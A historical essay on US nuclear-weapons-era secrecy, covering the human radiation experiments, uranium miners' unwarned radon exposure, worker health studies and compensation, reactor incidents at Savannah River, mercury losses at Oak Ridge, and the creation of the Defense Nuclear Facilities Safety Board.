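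Her timing was also lucky, because the Cold War was over and the new Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, was already reviewing what her department kept secret. At a press conference on 7 December 1993, O'Leary disclosed 204 nuclear tests the government had never announced, and said the plutonium experiments had appalled her. O'Leary's "openness initiative" reversed the usual assumption that the department would keep old records secret unless someone fought for their release.

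The GAO also published its list of deliberate releases late in 1993. After the discovery of the Green Run, Senator John Glenn had asked the GAO to look for others, and it found 12. When the Defense and Energy departments searched again, the count rose to several hundred.

On 15 January 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee, chaired by Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University. All 14 members were private citizens. Thirteen were experts in fields such as medicine, ethics, history and law, and one represented the public. Clinton ordered the agencies to give the committee all relevant documents, including secret ones.

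The Department of Energy said in its 1995 guide to the records that 3.2 million cubic feet survived, many poorly catalogued or not catalogued at all. The Advisory Committee and agency staff went through hundreds of thousands of documents. The committee also held 16 public meetings and heard more than 200 witnesses. It identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored experiments from 1944 to 1974, but for most of them it could not find out who the subjects were or what doses they had received. It therefore examined eight kinds of case closely. Its final report, published in October 1995, was 925 pages long by AIP's count.

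### What the committee found

In its final report, the Advisory Committee found that after about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of radiation research on human beings. In 1955 the AEC's medical advisers estimated that less than 5 per cent of its medical programme was classified. Most of the nearly 4,000 experiments were ordinary medical research, which typically involved small amounts of a radioactive tracer and probably hurt nobody. Much of the public had nevertheless taken the experiments to be a vast secret programme, and as late as June 1995 the *New York Times* was reporting, from committee officials, "hundreds of secret experiments on people".

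However, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, some tracer studies exposed children to a risk of thyroid cancer that would be unacceptable today. In several studies, patients died soon after receiving large doses of radiation.

Doctors in the 1940s and 1950s often experimented on patients without asking them, in open research as well as secret research, so secrecy is not the main explanation for the lack of consent. Secrecy did more harm afterwards, by preventing patients and their families from learning what had happened in time to complain or sue. The Pentagon also kept secret a 1953 memorandum that might have helped them, in which Defense Secretary Charles Wilson set requirements for consent in military experiments.

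Unclassified information could also be hard to get. The AEC publicly advertised the medical uses of its isotopes, including research on people, yet at times flatly denied that it experimented on human beings. In March 1955 George LeRoy, an AEC adviser, told the Senate that "a considerable amount of information" had not reached doctors and scientists.

The finding depends on the records that survived. The AEC's intelligence division probably had files on deliberate releases and on work for other agencies, but staff purged them in the 1970s and as late as 1989. The health department confirmed that it had done classified research for the military, but could no longer say what or how much. Some secret experiments may therefore be missing from the count, but the open research was so extensive that only a very large number of them would change the finding.

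The committee called the plutonium injections unethical. It thought the deliberate releases it could assess were unlikely to have directly harmed the public on their own, and that the worst effect of this history might be distrust of the government. It also criticised the government's treatment of uranium miners. It found some consent forms misleading in research in its own day, and noted that agencies could still do secret research on people and sometimes waive the requirement for consent. It also had doubts about whether environmental law would prevent another secret release.

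### Apologies, compensation and critics

The committee recommended a personal apology and financial compensation for two groups. The first was people who lost the chance to seek redress because the government hid information from them to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. The second was people injured by experiments that offered them no medical benefit, or in which doctors presented a controversial procedure as standard treatment.

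These conditions excluded most subjects. If doctors had experimented on a patient without his consent and then published the experiment, he would get nothing unless he could show that it had injured him. In most cases the records were too poor to show this.

Critics thought the committee too forgiving. In 1998 the physician David Egilman and colleagues accused it of a "flight from responsibility". They argued that officials and researchers had known consent was needed, and that the committee excused doctors by treating the question as unsettled at the time. The AEC's 1947 letters support this argument about its officials, but they are weaker evidence about doctors in ordinary hospitals, most of whom probably never saw them. Welsome also faulted the committee for its reluctance to blame individuals. It held officials and doctors accountable for the injections but rarely passed judgment on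 a named person. Jay Katz of Yale Law School, a member of the committee, wrote in a separate statement that its recommendations did too little to protect patients in current research.

Clinton apologised to the subjects on 3 October 1995, the day he received the committee's report. By 1997 the government had settled with 16 of the 18 plutonium patients' families, according to the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*. The other two families had not come forward. The committee had also recommended compensation for people in a few other experiments, but nobody could identify them. Clinton also told agencies to propose stricter rules for secret research on people. The rules would end waivers of consent and require agencies to tell subjects which agency was paying, keep permanent records and report each year how many people they had used.

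### The retreat from openness

The government put hundreds of thousands of pages on the internet, and the committee gave more than a million to the National Archives. In 1995 Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most of their historically valuable records once they were 25 years old.

Congress began to tighten declassification in 1998 because it worried that agencies were releasing nuclear weapons information by mistake in their hurry to open old files. It required them to screen the files for Restricted Data first. Reviewers did find weapons information in boxes already open to the public. But checking pages one by one was slow, and it used money and staff that could have gone to opening other records.

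After the attacks of September 2001, agencies took many documents off their websites. In 2002 Los Alamos removed thousands of unclassified technical reports. Private researchers had saved copies of many of them, and the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, put them back online. Meanwhile, other agencies were withdrawing paper records from the open shelves of the National Archives, at first without telling the public. The government's Information Security Oversight Office audited these withdrawals in 2006 and counted more than 25,000 records removed since 1995. It judged that about a quarter of the records it sampled should clearly not have been classified.

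## Uranium miners and weapons workers who were not told of their risks

All the plutonium and enriched uranium in American bombs was made from uranium ore. In 1948 the AEC guaranteed a price for ore, and prospectors and companies opened hundreds of mines on the Colorado Plateau, in Arizona, New Mexico, Utah and Colorado. Several thousand miners, many of them Navajo, worked in these mines, mostly underground. Their case is a good test of how much harm depended on official secrecy, because medical journals had already described the danger they faced and the government classified very little of the evidence.

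### What the European mines had shown

For centuries, miners in the Erzgebirge, the mountains between Germany and what is now the Czech Republic, had died young of a lung disease. In 1879 two researchers identified the disease as cancer. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *The Uranium Miners*, they reported that it killed about 75 per cent of the miners, who typically lived 20 years after first entering the mines. By 1932 Germany and Czechoslovakia were compensating miners for the disease. Wilhelm Hueper, who later ran the environmental cancer section of the National Cancer Institute, reviewed the evidence in English in 1942 and suggested that radon was the cause.

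Radium in the ore decays into radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the rock into the mine. Hueper's explanation was incomplete because the radon dose to the lungs seemed too small to cause cancer, and animals that breathed pure radon had not developed it. Other scientists suspected arsenic or cobalt in the rock, or an inherited weakness.

In 1951, William Bale of the University of Rochester and John Harley of the AEC worked out why the estimated radon dose had seemed too low to cause the European cancers. Radon decays into radioactive solids, called radon daughters, which stick to dust. Miners inhale the dust, some of it stays in their lungs, and the daughters damage the surrounding tissue with alpha particles. Including the daughters raised the estimated dose 76 times, enough to account for the cancers. It also explained the results of the animal experiments, which had used radon without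 the daughters. Blowing fresh air through a mine was a simple remedy, since it carries away both the gas and the dust.

### A study on the mine owners' terms

In August 1949 Colorado asked the Public Health Service to study its mines. Duncan Holaday, the engineer who directed the work, reported in February 1950 that radon levels in four mines on the Navajo reservation were "beyond all expectations" and that controls must begin as soon as possible. At a meeting in January 1951, the service's staff told the AEC that the levels would probably injure miners and that ventilation could reduce them. The radon limit for factories had been 10 picocuries (trillionths of a curie) per litre of air since 1941, and levels in the mines were ten to a thousand times higher. The participants nevertheless thought it "unrealistic" to set a limit for mines, and recommended more research.

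The Public Health Service had no right to enter privately owned mines, so its staff got in by promising the owners orally that they would not "alarm the miners". Holaday said that investigators had made such promises in industrial surveys for decades, but he also testified that "you knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing". In *Begay v. United States* (1984), a lawsuit by Navajo miners, Judge William Copple of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona attributed the silence to officials' fear that miners would quit and others would be hard to recruit, which would interrupt uranium production.

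From 1950, Public Health Service doctors examined miners, told each man about any abnormality they found, and sent the results to his own doctor. They said they were studying "miners' health". Early examinations could not have shown whether the men were safe, because lung cancer takes ten to twenty years to appear. Yet a June 1952 press release on the study opened with the statement that "no evidence of health damage from radioactivity had been found". The report itself contained a warning that conditions in the mines "may seriously affect the health of the worker", but the service sent it to officials and mining companies.

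The earliest federal warning to miners that the Advisory Committee could find was a pamphlet from late 1959. It said that radon might cause lung cancer and advised bringing fresh air to the rock face, but it did not mention the European miners or say how large the risk was. Holaday told Congress in 1979 that the service had made "every effort" to explain the situation to the men, which is hard to reconcile with his account of the promise.

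The committee's members disagreed about that promise. Some thought the service should have refused the owners' terms, even if that meant giving up the study. Others would have accepted the terms, then broken them once the danger was clear. A federal regulation in force from 1951 would have allowed this, because it let the Surgeon General disclose confidential findings to prevent a grave danger to public health. Researchers had known enough to recommend ventilation since 1951, and they could have told the miners so without knowing the exact safe limit. This weakens the best argument for keeping the promise, which is that researchers needed continued access to work out that limit.

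### Who could order ventilation

Merril Eisenbud, the AEC official who later handled the fallout warnings to photographic film manufacturers, reported on the mines in 1948. He and the AEC's New York office wanted to write health requirements into the contracts with mine operators. The office was already imposing limits on plants that processed beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs, after newspapers reported deaths among workers and neighbours.

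AEC headquarters replied that it had no legal authority over uranium mines, and it moved uranium buying from New York to Washington. Eisenbud recalled that the head of the New York office and many of its employees quit over the move, at least some because they thought it was meant to keep the AEC from dealing with the miners' health.

The argument that the AEC lacked authority over the mines had some merit. The Atomic Energy Act let it regulate uranium only after its "removal from its place of deposit in nature", and the District Court noted that the AEC had contracts with the mills that processed ore but no purchase contracts with the mines. But as the only buyer, the AEC could probably have required the mills to take ore only from ventilated mines, and it could have asked Congress for clearer powers. In 1956 an AEC medical official told its advisers that the tentative plan was to "sit tight"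 and leave the matter to the states. Eisenbud answered that the AEC should pay more for uranium if the price did not cover ventilation.

The AEC had authority over mines it owned and leased to private operators, but it did not begin systematic radon inspections there until 1959, when the first signs of extra lung cancers appeared. It then asked the Bureau of Mines to inspect these mines and closed some sections until the operators fixed them. Radon levels fell sharply within ten months. This is the best evidence of what a federal order could have achieved in the other mines, perhaps years earlier.

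In 1955 the Public Health Service proposed a limit of one "working level", or 300 picocuries of radon daughters per litre of air. This corresponded to 100 picocuries of radon, ten times the factory limit. Colorado, New Mexico and Utah put the limit in their mining codes, but New Mexico began enforcing its rules only in 1958, and Colorado and Utah waited until the 1960s. Arizona did little except take air samples. The Surgeon General told the AEC in 1958 that about 1,500 men in some 300 mines were working with poor air controls or none, and suggested that the government use its leverage as sole buyer.

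Cost was also in dispute. A Colorado official reportedly said in 1960 that 98 per cent of the mines would have to suspend work if the state enforced the 1955 limit, but the Public Health Service had found ventilation relatively inexpensive. Both could be true, because a mine that needed only fans would still have had to stop work until it had them.

In 1967 the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, set an enforceable federal limit of 0.3 working levels under a 1936 law on government contracts. He told Congress that this came after "seventeen years of debate". During the 1950s, levels in some mines had been more than a thousand times what the Public Health Service recommended.

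### The deaths

The study eventually covered 3,238 white miners and 757 others, mainly Navajo, according to the federal National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The Advisory Committee gives a slightly larger total of 4,100. By 1990, 410 of them had died of lung cancer, compared with about 75 expected. The 335 extra deaths amount to about one miner in twelve.

Radon may not have caused all of the miners' lung cancer deaths, because most of the miners smoked. At face value, the mines caused 335 of the 410 deaths, or about 82 per cent. A 1994 reanalysis of eleven studies of miners put radon's share of lung cancers at more than half. Even half would be about 200 deaths, so this harm is far better established than the harm from the iodine released at Hanford.

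Judge Copple had "no doubt" that the miners' exposure explained their high rate of lung cancer. He still ruled against them, under the same exception for policy decisions that courts later used to reject claims from people downwind of the Nevada tests. He wrote that the miners' situation "cries for redress", and in 1990 Congress included miners in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act.

### A hazard in the open

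In 1954 and 1957 the Public Health Service published guides to controlling radon, and congressional committees discussed the mines several times in the 1950s. In 1960 Public Health Service scientists told the governors of the mining states that miners were dying of lung cancer at several times the normal rate, and Time's *Uranium Miners' Cancer* reported to the public that the rate was five times normal. Enforcement remained patchy for years.

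Classification therefore explains little of this harm, although officials did withhold information informally, as with the promise to the mine owners. Hueper described another case, from 1952, when he was due to address the Colorado Medical Society. By his account, the AEC's Shields Warren asked for the European cancer rates to be deleted from the talk, and the director of Hueper's institute ordered him to delete them. Hueper refused to go. Warren then asked for his dismissal, but Hueper kept his job.

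Openness among experts did not protect the miners, because the people who understood the danger did not tell them and no agency would take responsibility for it. The beryllium case suggests that wider publicity might have helped. But beryllium made people ill soon after exposure, so its victims were visible early, while the harm to miners was not visible until the late 1950s. Publicity alone might have achieved less for a disease that would not appear for another ten years.

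### Blood counts and lawsuits

Inside the plants, by contrast, the AEC measured workers' exposure and held the results. At Los Alamos, for example, some of the chemists who prepared radioactive lanthanum had low white blood cell counts. A study of ten people at the laboratory found a gradual fall in lymphocytes, a type of white cell, at an average exposure of about 0.2 roentgens a week, less than half the limit at the time. The group was small, but if radiation caused the fall, the limit was too lax.

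In a 1946 memo, officials were already treating the classification of health reports as a guard against lawsuits. In September 1947, the medical adviser Albert Holland proposed classifying papers on health hazards. He also drafted a definition of unclassified medical papers that excluded any likely to cause "mass hysteria" among employees or the public, or to encourage claims against the AEC or its contractors. According to the Advisory Committee, he wanted to keep secret any insurance statistics that referred directly to hazards in the plants.

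In December 1948 the declassification staff sent the blood study to the AEC's Insurance Branch, which replied twelve days later with a warning about the "shattering effect" on morale. The insurance staff worried about what employees would think of the standards meant to protect them, but the employees had the strongest reason to know if those standards were wrong.

The AEC did not classify the study, so the warning is better evidence of what the AEC's insurance staff wanted than of what workers could read. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *The Records of Our Past* reports that DOE could find only fragments of both branches' files, so nobody can now tell how often the AEC followed such advice. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) makes a more serious charge, that government doctors at Oak Ridge did not tell workers they had illnesses probably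 caused by radiation. The article does not say how many workers or which illnesses were involved.

### The Mancuso dispute

More than half a million people had worked in the complex by the early 1990s, but the AEC did no adequate research in its first two decades on whether radiation was shortening their lives. It began paying for a large study in 1964. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh spent five years on a pilot, which included saving paper records from destruction and making them readable by computer, according to Oak Ridge Associated Universities, a contractor that later took over part of the work.

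The epidemiologist Thomas Mancuso led the study. In 1974 Samuel Milham, of Washington state's health department, found from death certificates that cancer accounted for an unusually large share of deaths among former Hanford workers. The AEC asked Mancuso to endorse a statement that his data showed no such excess. He had found none so far, but he refused because he thought it was too early to say. The AEC's successor ended his contract in 1977 and gave the work to its own contractors. Officials cited his approaching retirement, among other reasons.

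Mancuso and two British colleagues, Alice Stewart and George Kneale, published their results that year in the journal *Health Physics*. Workers who had died of cancer had received higher average radiation doses than those who had died of other causes. The link was strongest for cancers of the bone marrow, pancreas and lung. The three researchers calculated that about 12 rad would double a person's risk of dying of cancer, a dose a worker could legally receive in under three years.

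Government and outside scientists objected to the method, because it compared dead workers only with other dead workers and left out everyone still alive. Cancer's share of deaths changes with age and from decade to decade, and so did the doses at Hanford, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. They also thought the result implausible. If 12 rad doubles the risk, a dose of *D* rad multiplies it by

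*R* = 1 + *D*/12.

A person receives about 6 rad from natural sources by age 60, which gives *R* = 1.5 and would mean that natural radiation causes a third of all cancers at that age. For atomic bomb survivors who received 100 rad, *R* would be more than 9, but their actual cancer rate rose by roughly half. Stewart replied that the survivors were unusually hardy because weaker people had died before anyone began counting.

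Ethel Gilbert and Sidney Marks reanalysed the Hanford deaths at Battelle's laboratory there. They found no link between dose and all cancers combined, or between dose and leukaemia. They did find links with pancreatic cancer and multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, but these were based on few deaths. DOE could also point out that Hanford workers died at lower rates than the general public. This was weak reassurance because people with jobs are usually healthier than the population as a whole, a bias the National Academies call the "healthy worker effect".

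Later evidence suggests that both sides were partly right. In a 2015 study of about 300,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, cancer deaths did increase with dose, but the increase implied a doubling dose of about 200 rad, over 15 times Mancuso's figure.

The scientific objections to Mancuso's study were therefore sound, but they did not justify cutting off his access to the data. The agency generally kept workers' records from outsiders, so most independent scientists could not check its contractors' results, although the contractors could check Mancuso's. Physicians attacked this practice in *A Critical Review of the Department of Energy's Epidemiologic Research*. In 1990 DOE agreed to transfer management of many of its worker studies to NIOSH.

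### Compensation when dose records are missing

In 2000 Congress passed the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act. Part B of the law pays $150,000, plus medical costs, to workers with beryllium disease, silicosis or cancer caused by radiation. In 2004 Congress added Part E, which covers contractors' employees made ill by toxic substances. The Department of Labor administers both parts. Uranium miners who qualify under the 1990 Act can receive a further $50,000.

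For most cancers, NIOSH first estimates the worker's dose. The Labor Department then applies the same formula as in the Hanford lawsuits, (*R* − 1)/*R*, and pays if the result is at least 50 per cent. The department uses a value of *R* so high that there is only a 1 per cent chance of the true one being higher, whereas a court uses the best estimate. Greater uncertainty about the dose raises this upper value and so improves the worker's chances. If the best estimate is 1.4 and the upper value is 2.2, for example, the best estimate gives a probability of 29 per cent, which would lose in court, but the upper value gives 55 per cent, and the worker is paid.

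The government can add a group of workers to a "Special Exposure Cohort" if records are too poor for NIOSH to estimate their radiation doses accurately and radiation may have endangered their health. Members who worked at the site for long enough, usually 250 days, and have one of 22 listed cancers receive payment without a dose estimate. Congress put workers at three uranium enrichment plants in the cohort from the start.

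This makes the government, which was responsible for keeping the records, bear the consequences when they are missing. It also has the odd result that a worker with complete records and a moderate dose can be denied compensation while a colleague in the cohort with the same cancer receives it. Prostate cancer is not on the list of covered cancers, so cohort members who have it must still rely on whatever part of their dose NIOSH can estimate.

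The gaps in the records extend beyond the early Cold War. In 2026 the Labor Department issued instructions for a new cohort class covering Savannah River workers from 1991 to 1993 (Hanauer, 2026, *Department of Labor's Presentation*).

By 7 August 2026 the department had received 376,713 claims concerning 155,150 workers, and new claims were still arriving at about 260 a week. It had paid $16.5 billion in compensation and almost as much in medical bills, about $33 billion in all. The rules are designed to favour claimants, so these totals don't measure how many people the plants made ill.

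## Savannah River, Oak Ridge and the end of self-regulation

An agency that regulates itself depends on its own staff and contractors to report what goes wrong. During the 1980s, Congress learned that reports of problems at two large weapons plants had either failed to reach Washington or stayed secret for years. The scandals that followed led to the first outside rules for the weapons complex.

### Thirty incidents at Savannah River

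Du Pont built the Savannah River plant for the AEC in the early 1950s and ran its five reactors until 1989. The reactors made plutonium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosive power of nearly all American warheads. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so the government needed a steady supply to replace what decayed in its warheads.

In 1985 G. C. Ridgely, a Du Pont supervisor, sent his superiors a memo ranking the 30 "reactor incidents of greatest significance" since 1957. Two congressional committees made it public at a joint hearing on 30 September 1988. According to Physics Today's *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage and Fear*, Ridgely attributed many of the incidents to "gross procedural violations". In 1960, for example, operators restarting a reactor let its power rise at more than 12 times the safe rate.

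Frederick Christensen, a Du Pont engineer, described another close call in a memo he wrote when he retired in 1981. In 1965 a foreman tried to stop a coolant leak by shutting off the water to a reactor, which might have caused a steam explosion. A senior supervisor stopped him, and Christensen wrote that "one trained man stood between us and disaster."

Newspapers paid most attention to an accident in 1970, in which they said fuel rods had melted. Longtin (1973), in *Source Rod Failure and Subsequent Decontamination*, probably describes the same event, but he reports that a source rod, rather than fuel, melted above the reactor. Source rods supply neutrons for checking the instruments at start-up. The antimony inside becomes radioactive in the reactor and heats itself. On 9 November 1970 operators lifted the rod out and hung it in the air while they replaced its housing. They had trouble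 fitting the new one, and after about 14 minutes the rod's aluminium casing began to melt.

About 80,000 curies escaped into the reactor room. An alarm sounded soon after five in the morning, but somebody silenced it, and nobody investigated until the next shift arrived at eight. The building's filters worked well, and only about 0.003 curies reached the outside air. The cleanup took 850 people three months.

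Longtin was a Du Pont employee, and the government had been selling his report to the public since 1973 for three dollars. If this was the accident on Ridgely's list, it was little known in 1988 but not secret.

### What headquarters knew

On the day of the hearing, DOE said it had not known about the accidents until that August, when its inspectors began investigating a power surge at one of the reactors (Associated Press, *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant*). Four days later, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the department had reversed itself. Du Pont had told both DOE and the AEC about the incidents.

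The company said it had notified the government's regional offices. Forrest Remick, vice-chairman of a safety committee that advised the plant, supported this account in *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River* (1988). He wrote that the plant had used a formal incident-reporting system since 1967 and sent DOE daily, monthly and half-yearly reports. Ridgely had drawn up his list because the committee wanted staff to learn from past mistakes. The plant showed the list to the committee in 1986 and later presented the information to a National Academy of Sciences panel. Remick was defending a plant he had helped to oversee, but DOE's reversal supports his main point.

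The reports seem to have gone no further than the regional office. Glenn Seaborg, a former chairman of the AEC, did not recall hearing about many of the incidents. Robert Seamans, who had led the AEC's short-lived successor, suggested that local managers might not have wanted to worry their superiors, get operators into trouble, frighten the neighbours or raise doubts about the supply of plutonium and tritium. He was guessing, but managers in companies with no military secrets can have similar reasons for hiding bad news from head office.

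Classification cannot have been the main obstacle, because the heads of these agencies were entitled to read such reports. It mattered more for members of Congress, journalists and independent engineers, who might have asked about the incidents if they had known of them.

Du Pont's chairman, Richard Heckert, pointed out that 26 of the 30 incidents dated from before 1980 and that none had harmed a worker. By Christensen's account, though, it was partly luck that no worker was harmed.

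Officials could also keep a report from the public without classifying it. William Lawless, a DOE engineer at Savannah River, wrote an unclassified report criticising the plant's storage of nuclear waste. His superiors never declared the report "final", so the department did not routinely release it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DOE and its own nuclear waste*. His former boss said the information was too old and that Du Pont had already adopted several of the recommendations.

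### A restart that nobody checked

The power surge that led to the inquiry was minor. Remick, who investigated it, found that the P reactor's power had drifted up by 2 per cent and that an operator had corrected it within 20 seconds. Dexter Peach of the GAO agreed that the drift was harmless, but in *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River* (1988) he was more concerned about what had happened three days earlier, which Remick's article did not discuss.

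DOE had shut the reactor down in April 1988 to check whether it could withstand an earthquake, and had left a large batch of tritium inside. Over four months, a fraction

1 − 2^(−0.33/12.3) ≈ 0.018

of the tritium decayed into helium-3. That is only about 2 per cent, but helium-3 absorbs neutrons very strongly and so holds back the chain reaction. The engineer who predicted how far operators would have to withdraw the control rods did not allow for it. He also left out the effect of three control rods that were still in the reactor.

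When the operators restarted the reactor on 7 August, the prediction was off by about one and a half times the largest discrepancy ever seen at the plant. This was nearly three times the discrepancy that would have forced a commercial operator to shut down if he could not explain it. An unexplained discrepancy is dangerous because the operators do not know what is suppressing the reaction. If the cause suddenly disappeared, power could rise too fast for anyone to prevent serious damage. The operators told their supervisor, who discussed it with the engineer, and they carried on with the restart.

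The reactor could not hold its power, and operators shut it down early on 9 August. Du Pont gave DOE an explanation that day, and DOE relied on it to approve another restart, though nobody had reviewed the company's analysis. The head of DOE's local safety branch told the GAO that his group lacked both the expertise and the resources to check it. On 15 August DOE learned that the discrepancy had been about twice as large as it had believed, and two days later Du Pont shut the reactor down again. The chairman of DOE's new safety advisory committee had learned of the problem from a newspaper reporter.

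In this case the local office knew about the shutdown at once but could not judge the explanation. More reporting would not have helped much without engineers who could challenge Du Pont's engineers.

The publicity did not quickly change habits at the plant either. In January 1989 operators damaged pipes and valves in one of the idle reactors, and managers took nearly three days to report it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Management Blamed for A-Plant Errors* (1989).

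### Mercury at Oak Ridge

Hydrogen bombs use lithium-6, the rarer of lithium's two natural isotopes. From 1954 to 1962, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge separated it using enormous quantities of mercury. Union Carbide, which ran the plant, recorded the mercury losses in a classified report in 1977.

By March 1983 state inspectors were testing the creek near the plant. Salem Press reports that they found 18 parts per million of mercury in the sediment, compared with a natural level of 0.5. The editor of the *Appalachian Observer*, a small local newspaper, heard of the 1977 report and requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. DOE released most of it on 17 May 1983.

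About 2.4 million pounds (1,100 tonnes) of mercury had been "lost or unaccounted for", according to Y-12 (2012), the plant's own history column. Most of it was simply missing from the inventory, although Library of Congress' *DNFSB*, a history of the complex's later safety board, treats the whole amount as discharged. EBSCO's *Mercury releases in Oak Ridge, Tennessee* gives 475,000 pounds for the amount that entered East Fork Poplar Creek, which runs through the town, while Y-12's *Union Carbide's Last 20 Years in Oak Ridge* (2013) gives 238,000. The lower figure comes from Bill Wilcox, who led Union Carbide's investigation in 1983. He had the records and the surviving staff to draw on, but he was investigating his own employer.

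Wilcox's team found that the plant's health staff knew from the start that mercury was dangerous to handle. The staff took hundreds of thousands of air samples, tested workers' urine repeatedly and routinely measured the mercury in the creek. According to Wilcox, biologists did not realise until about 1970 that bacteria in streams can turn mercury into methylmercury, which poisons people who eat the fish. He added that dozens of other American plants discharged at least as much mercury, though into larger rivers that diluted it.

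This defence is fair for the 1950s and 1960s but not for the 1970s. Oak Ridge's scientists carried out one of the first surveys of the problem, so after 1970 staff there had the measurements and knew why they mattered. Residents and state officials did not see the record of losses for another 13 years.

Officials originally kept the mercury figures secret because they might have helped the Soviet Union work out how much lithium-6 the plant was making. That reason was much weaker by 1983, two decades after the work had stopped. Another of the plant's columns, Y-12 (2012), defends the staff for keeping the secret until the rules allowed them to disclose it. The staff did follow the rules, but the officials who could have declassified the losses did so only after the newspaper asked.

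### Hazardous waste law reaches the plants

DOE held that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the weapons plants from the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a hazardous waste law Congress had passed in 1976. After the mercury disclosures, an environmental group sued over Y-12 in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation v. Hodel*. DOE argued that Congress had left waste disposal at the plant to the department, and that outside regulation might require it to disclose data on nuclear materials that Congress had restricted.

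Judge Robert Taylor rejected this on 13 April 1984 and ruled that the waste law applied to Y-12. He imposed no damages, citing the plant's defence work and DOE's promise to clean up. The ruling gave the Environmental Protection Agency and the states a legal basis for regulating the complex's hazardous chemical waste, but the law did not cover radioactive material as such or reactor safety. In 1987 DOE accepted that the law also covered the chemical part of "mixed" waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous.

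Fernald, a uranium-processing plant in Ohio, gave the states another reason to press for control. In December 1984 DOE disclosed that the plant had released excessive amounts of uranium dust through its ventilation system over three months. Hearings held by Senator John Glenn of Ohio revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the Greater Miami River valley over three decades.

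Ohio sued DOE over Fernald and asked for fines. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly allowed states to fine federal agencies for past violations of the waste law. Congress responded within months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states and the Environmental Protection Agency penalise federal sites for hazardous waste violations much as they would a private company. The act also required DOE to write plans for treating its mixed waste and submit them to regulators for approval. Taxpayers pay these fines, so they probably deter a federal agency less than a company, but states no longer had to rely on DOE to comply voluntarily.

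### After Chernobyl

By the mid-1980s the weapons reactors had fallen behind commercial ones on safety. In the 1950s the AEC had held both to fairly loose standards, and the same expert committee had reviewed them. But commercial plants needed licences, and licensing brought public hearings, published rules and lawsuits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put inspectors at every commercial reactor and demanded better training. A DOE review in 1981 found only isolated improvements at the department's own reactors.

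The comparison suggests that outside scrutiny makes plants safer, but it is not a clean test. The 1979 accident happened at a commercial plant, so the pressure fell on that industry. In the early 1980s the government was also expanding its nuclear arsenal, and weapons plants put off maintenance to meet production targets.

The Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 turned attention to the US weapons reactors. Like the Chernobyl reactor, Hanford's N reactor used graphite and had no containment building strong enough to hold in a major explosion. Energy Secretary John Herrington brought in outside experts to examine it and the reactors at Savannah River. In October 1987 a National Research Council panel described DOE's arrangements as "a loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors". It also found about 200 reactor incidents whose causes nobody had established.

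These reviews led to changes at DOE's reactors. From 1979 to 1986, four reactors at Savannah River had run at power levels well above what their emergency cooling systems could handle in an accident. DOE began reducing their power in late 1986, after the panel recommended it and a Senate committee took an interest. It also shut down the N reactor, which never made plutonium again.

Earlier advisers had been less successful. In the late 1950s the AEC's reactor safety committee called a containment dome for the N reactor "essential", but the AEC built the reactor without one. A 1966 report urging major safety reforms stayed hidden for 21 years. The experts of the 1980s probably had more effect because they published their findings while Congress was paying attention. An agency can much more easily ignore advice it receives in private.

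### The Safety Board

Congress used this idea when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988. The Board has five seats for nuclear safety experts, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. It examines safety at the weapons plants and advises the Secretary of Energy.

Members of Congress had disagreed about how much power to give the outside oversight body. Under one House bill, an outside administrator could have suspended work at a dangerous plant. The Senate Armed Services Committee worried that outsiders might stop weapons production, or spend their time on minor risks in old buildings the government meant to replace. Supporters of a stronger body replied that DOE had ignored "toothless" advisers for decades. DOE's under secretary, Joseph Salgado, argued that public scrutiny would be enough to make the Secretary take advice seriously.

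Congress gave the Board strong powers to investigate but almost none to enforce. It can investigate accidents, subpoena witnesses and documents, and review the designs of new plants. It cannot set binding rules, issue fines or close a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can do all three, and *Physics Today* predicted in 1988 that the Board would operate like it. The Secretary can reject the Board's formal recommendations but must answer them publicly. DOE still regulates its own nuclear safety. In April 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, by a DOE official (Sosson, 2026), quoted the Board's mission of advising the Secretary "in the role of the Secretary as operator and regulator".

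The Board shows how outsiders can inspect secret sites and still inform the public. Experts with security clearances go into the plants, see whatever they need, and write unclassified reports. This works because an inspector can usually describe a faulty pipe or a fire risk without revealing anything about a weapon's design. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025), for example, describes the Board's 10 October 2025 report to DOE on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos as part of a continuing evaluation. The public still has to trust the Board about anything it leaves out, but its members do not work for the department they are judging.

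It is hard to tell how much safer the Board has made the complex, because the Board began work just as the most dangerous operations were ending. Physics Today reported in 1991 that all the reactors the government had traditionally used to make plutonium and tritium had closed during the previous three years. President George H. W. Bush's administration wanted to restart production as a matter of principle, so officials were not simply closing plants they had no use for. But the Cold War was ending, and Herrington had already said that the country was "awash in plutonium", so the government gave up much less by waiting for safety improvements than it would have in 1955.

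### Could there be another Green Run?

In 1995 the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) considered whether the government could carry out another secret release like the Green Run at Hanford. Its answer was "a qualified yes". The committee thought an exact repeat was unlikely, because such a test would now have little scientific or military value, but that officials could still take other actions in secret that raised the same concerns.

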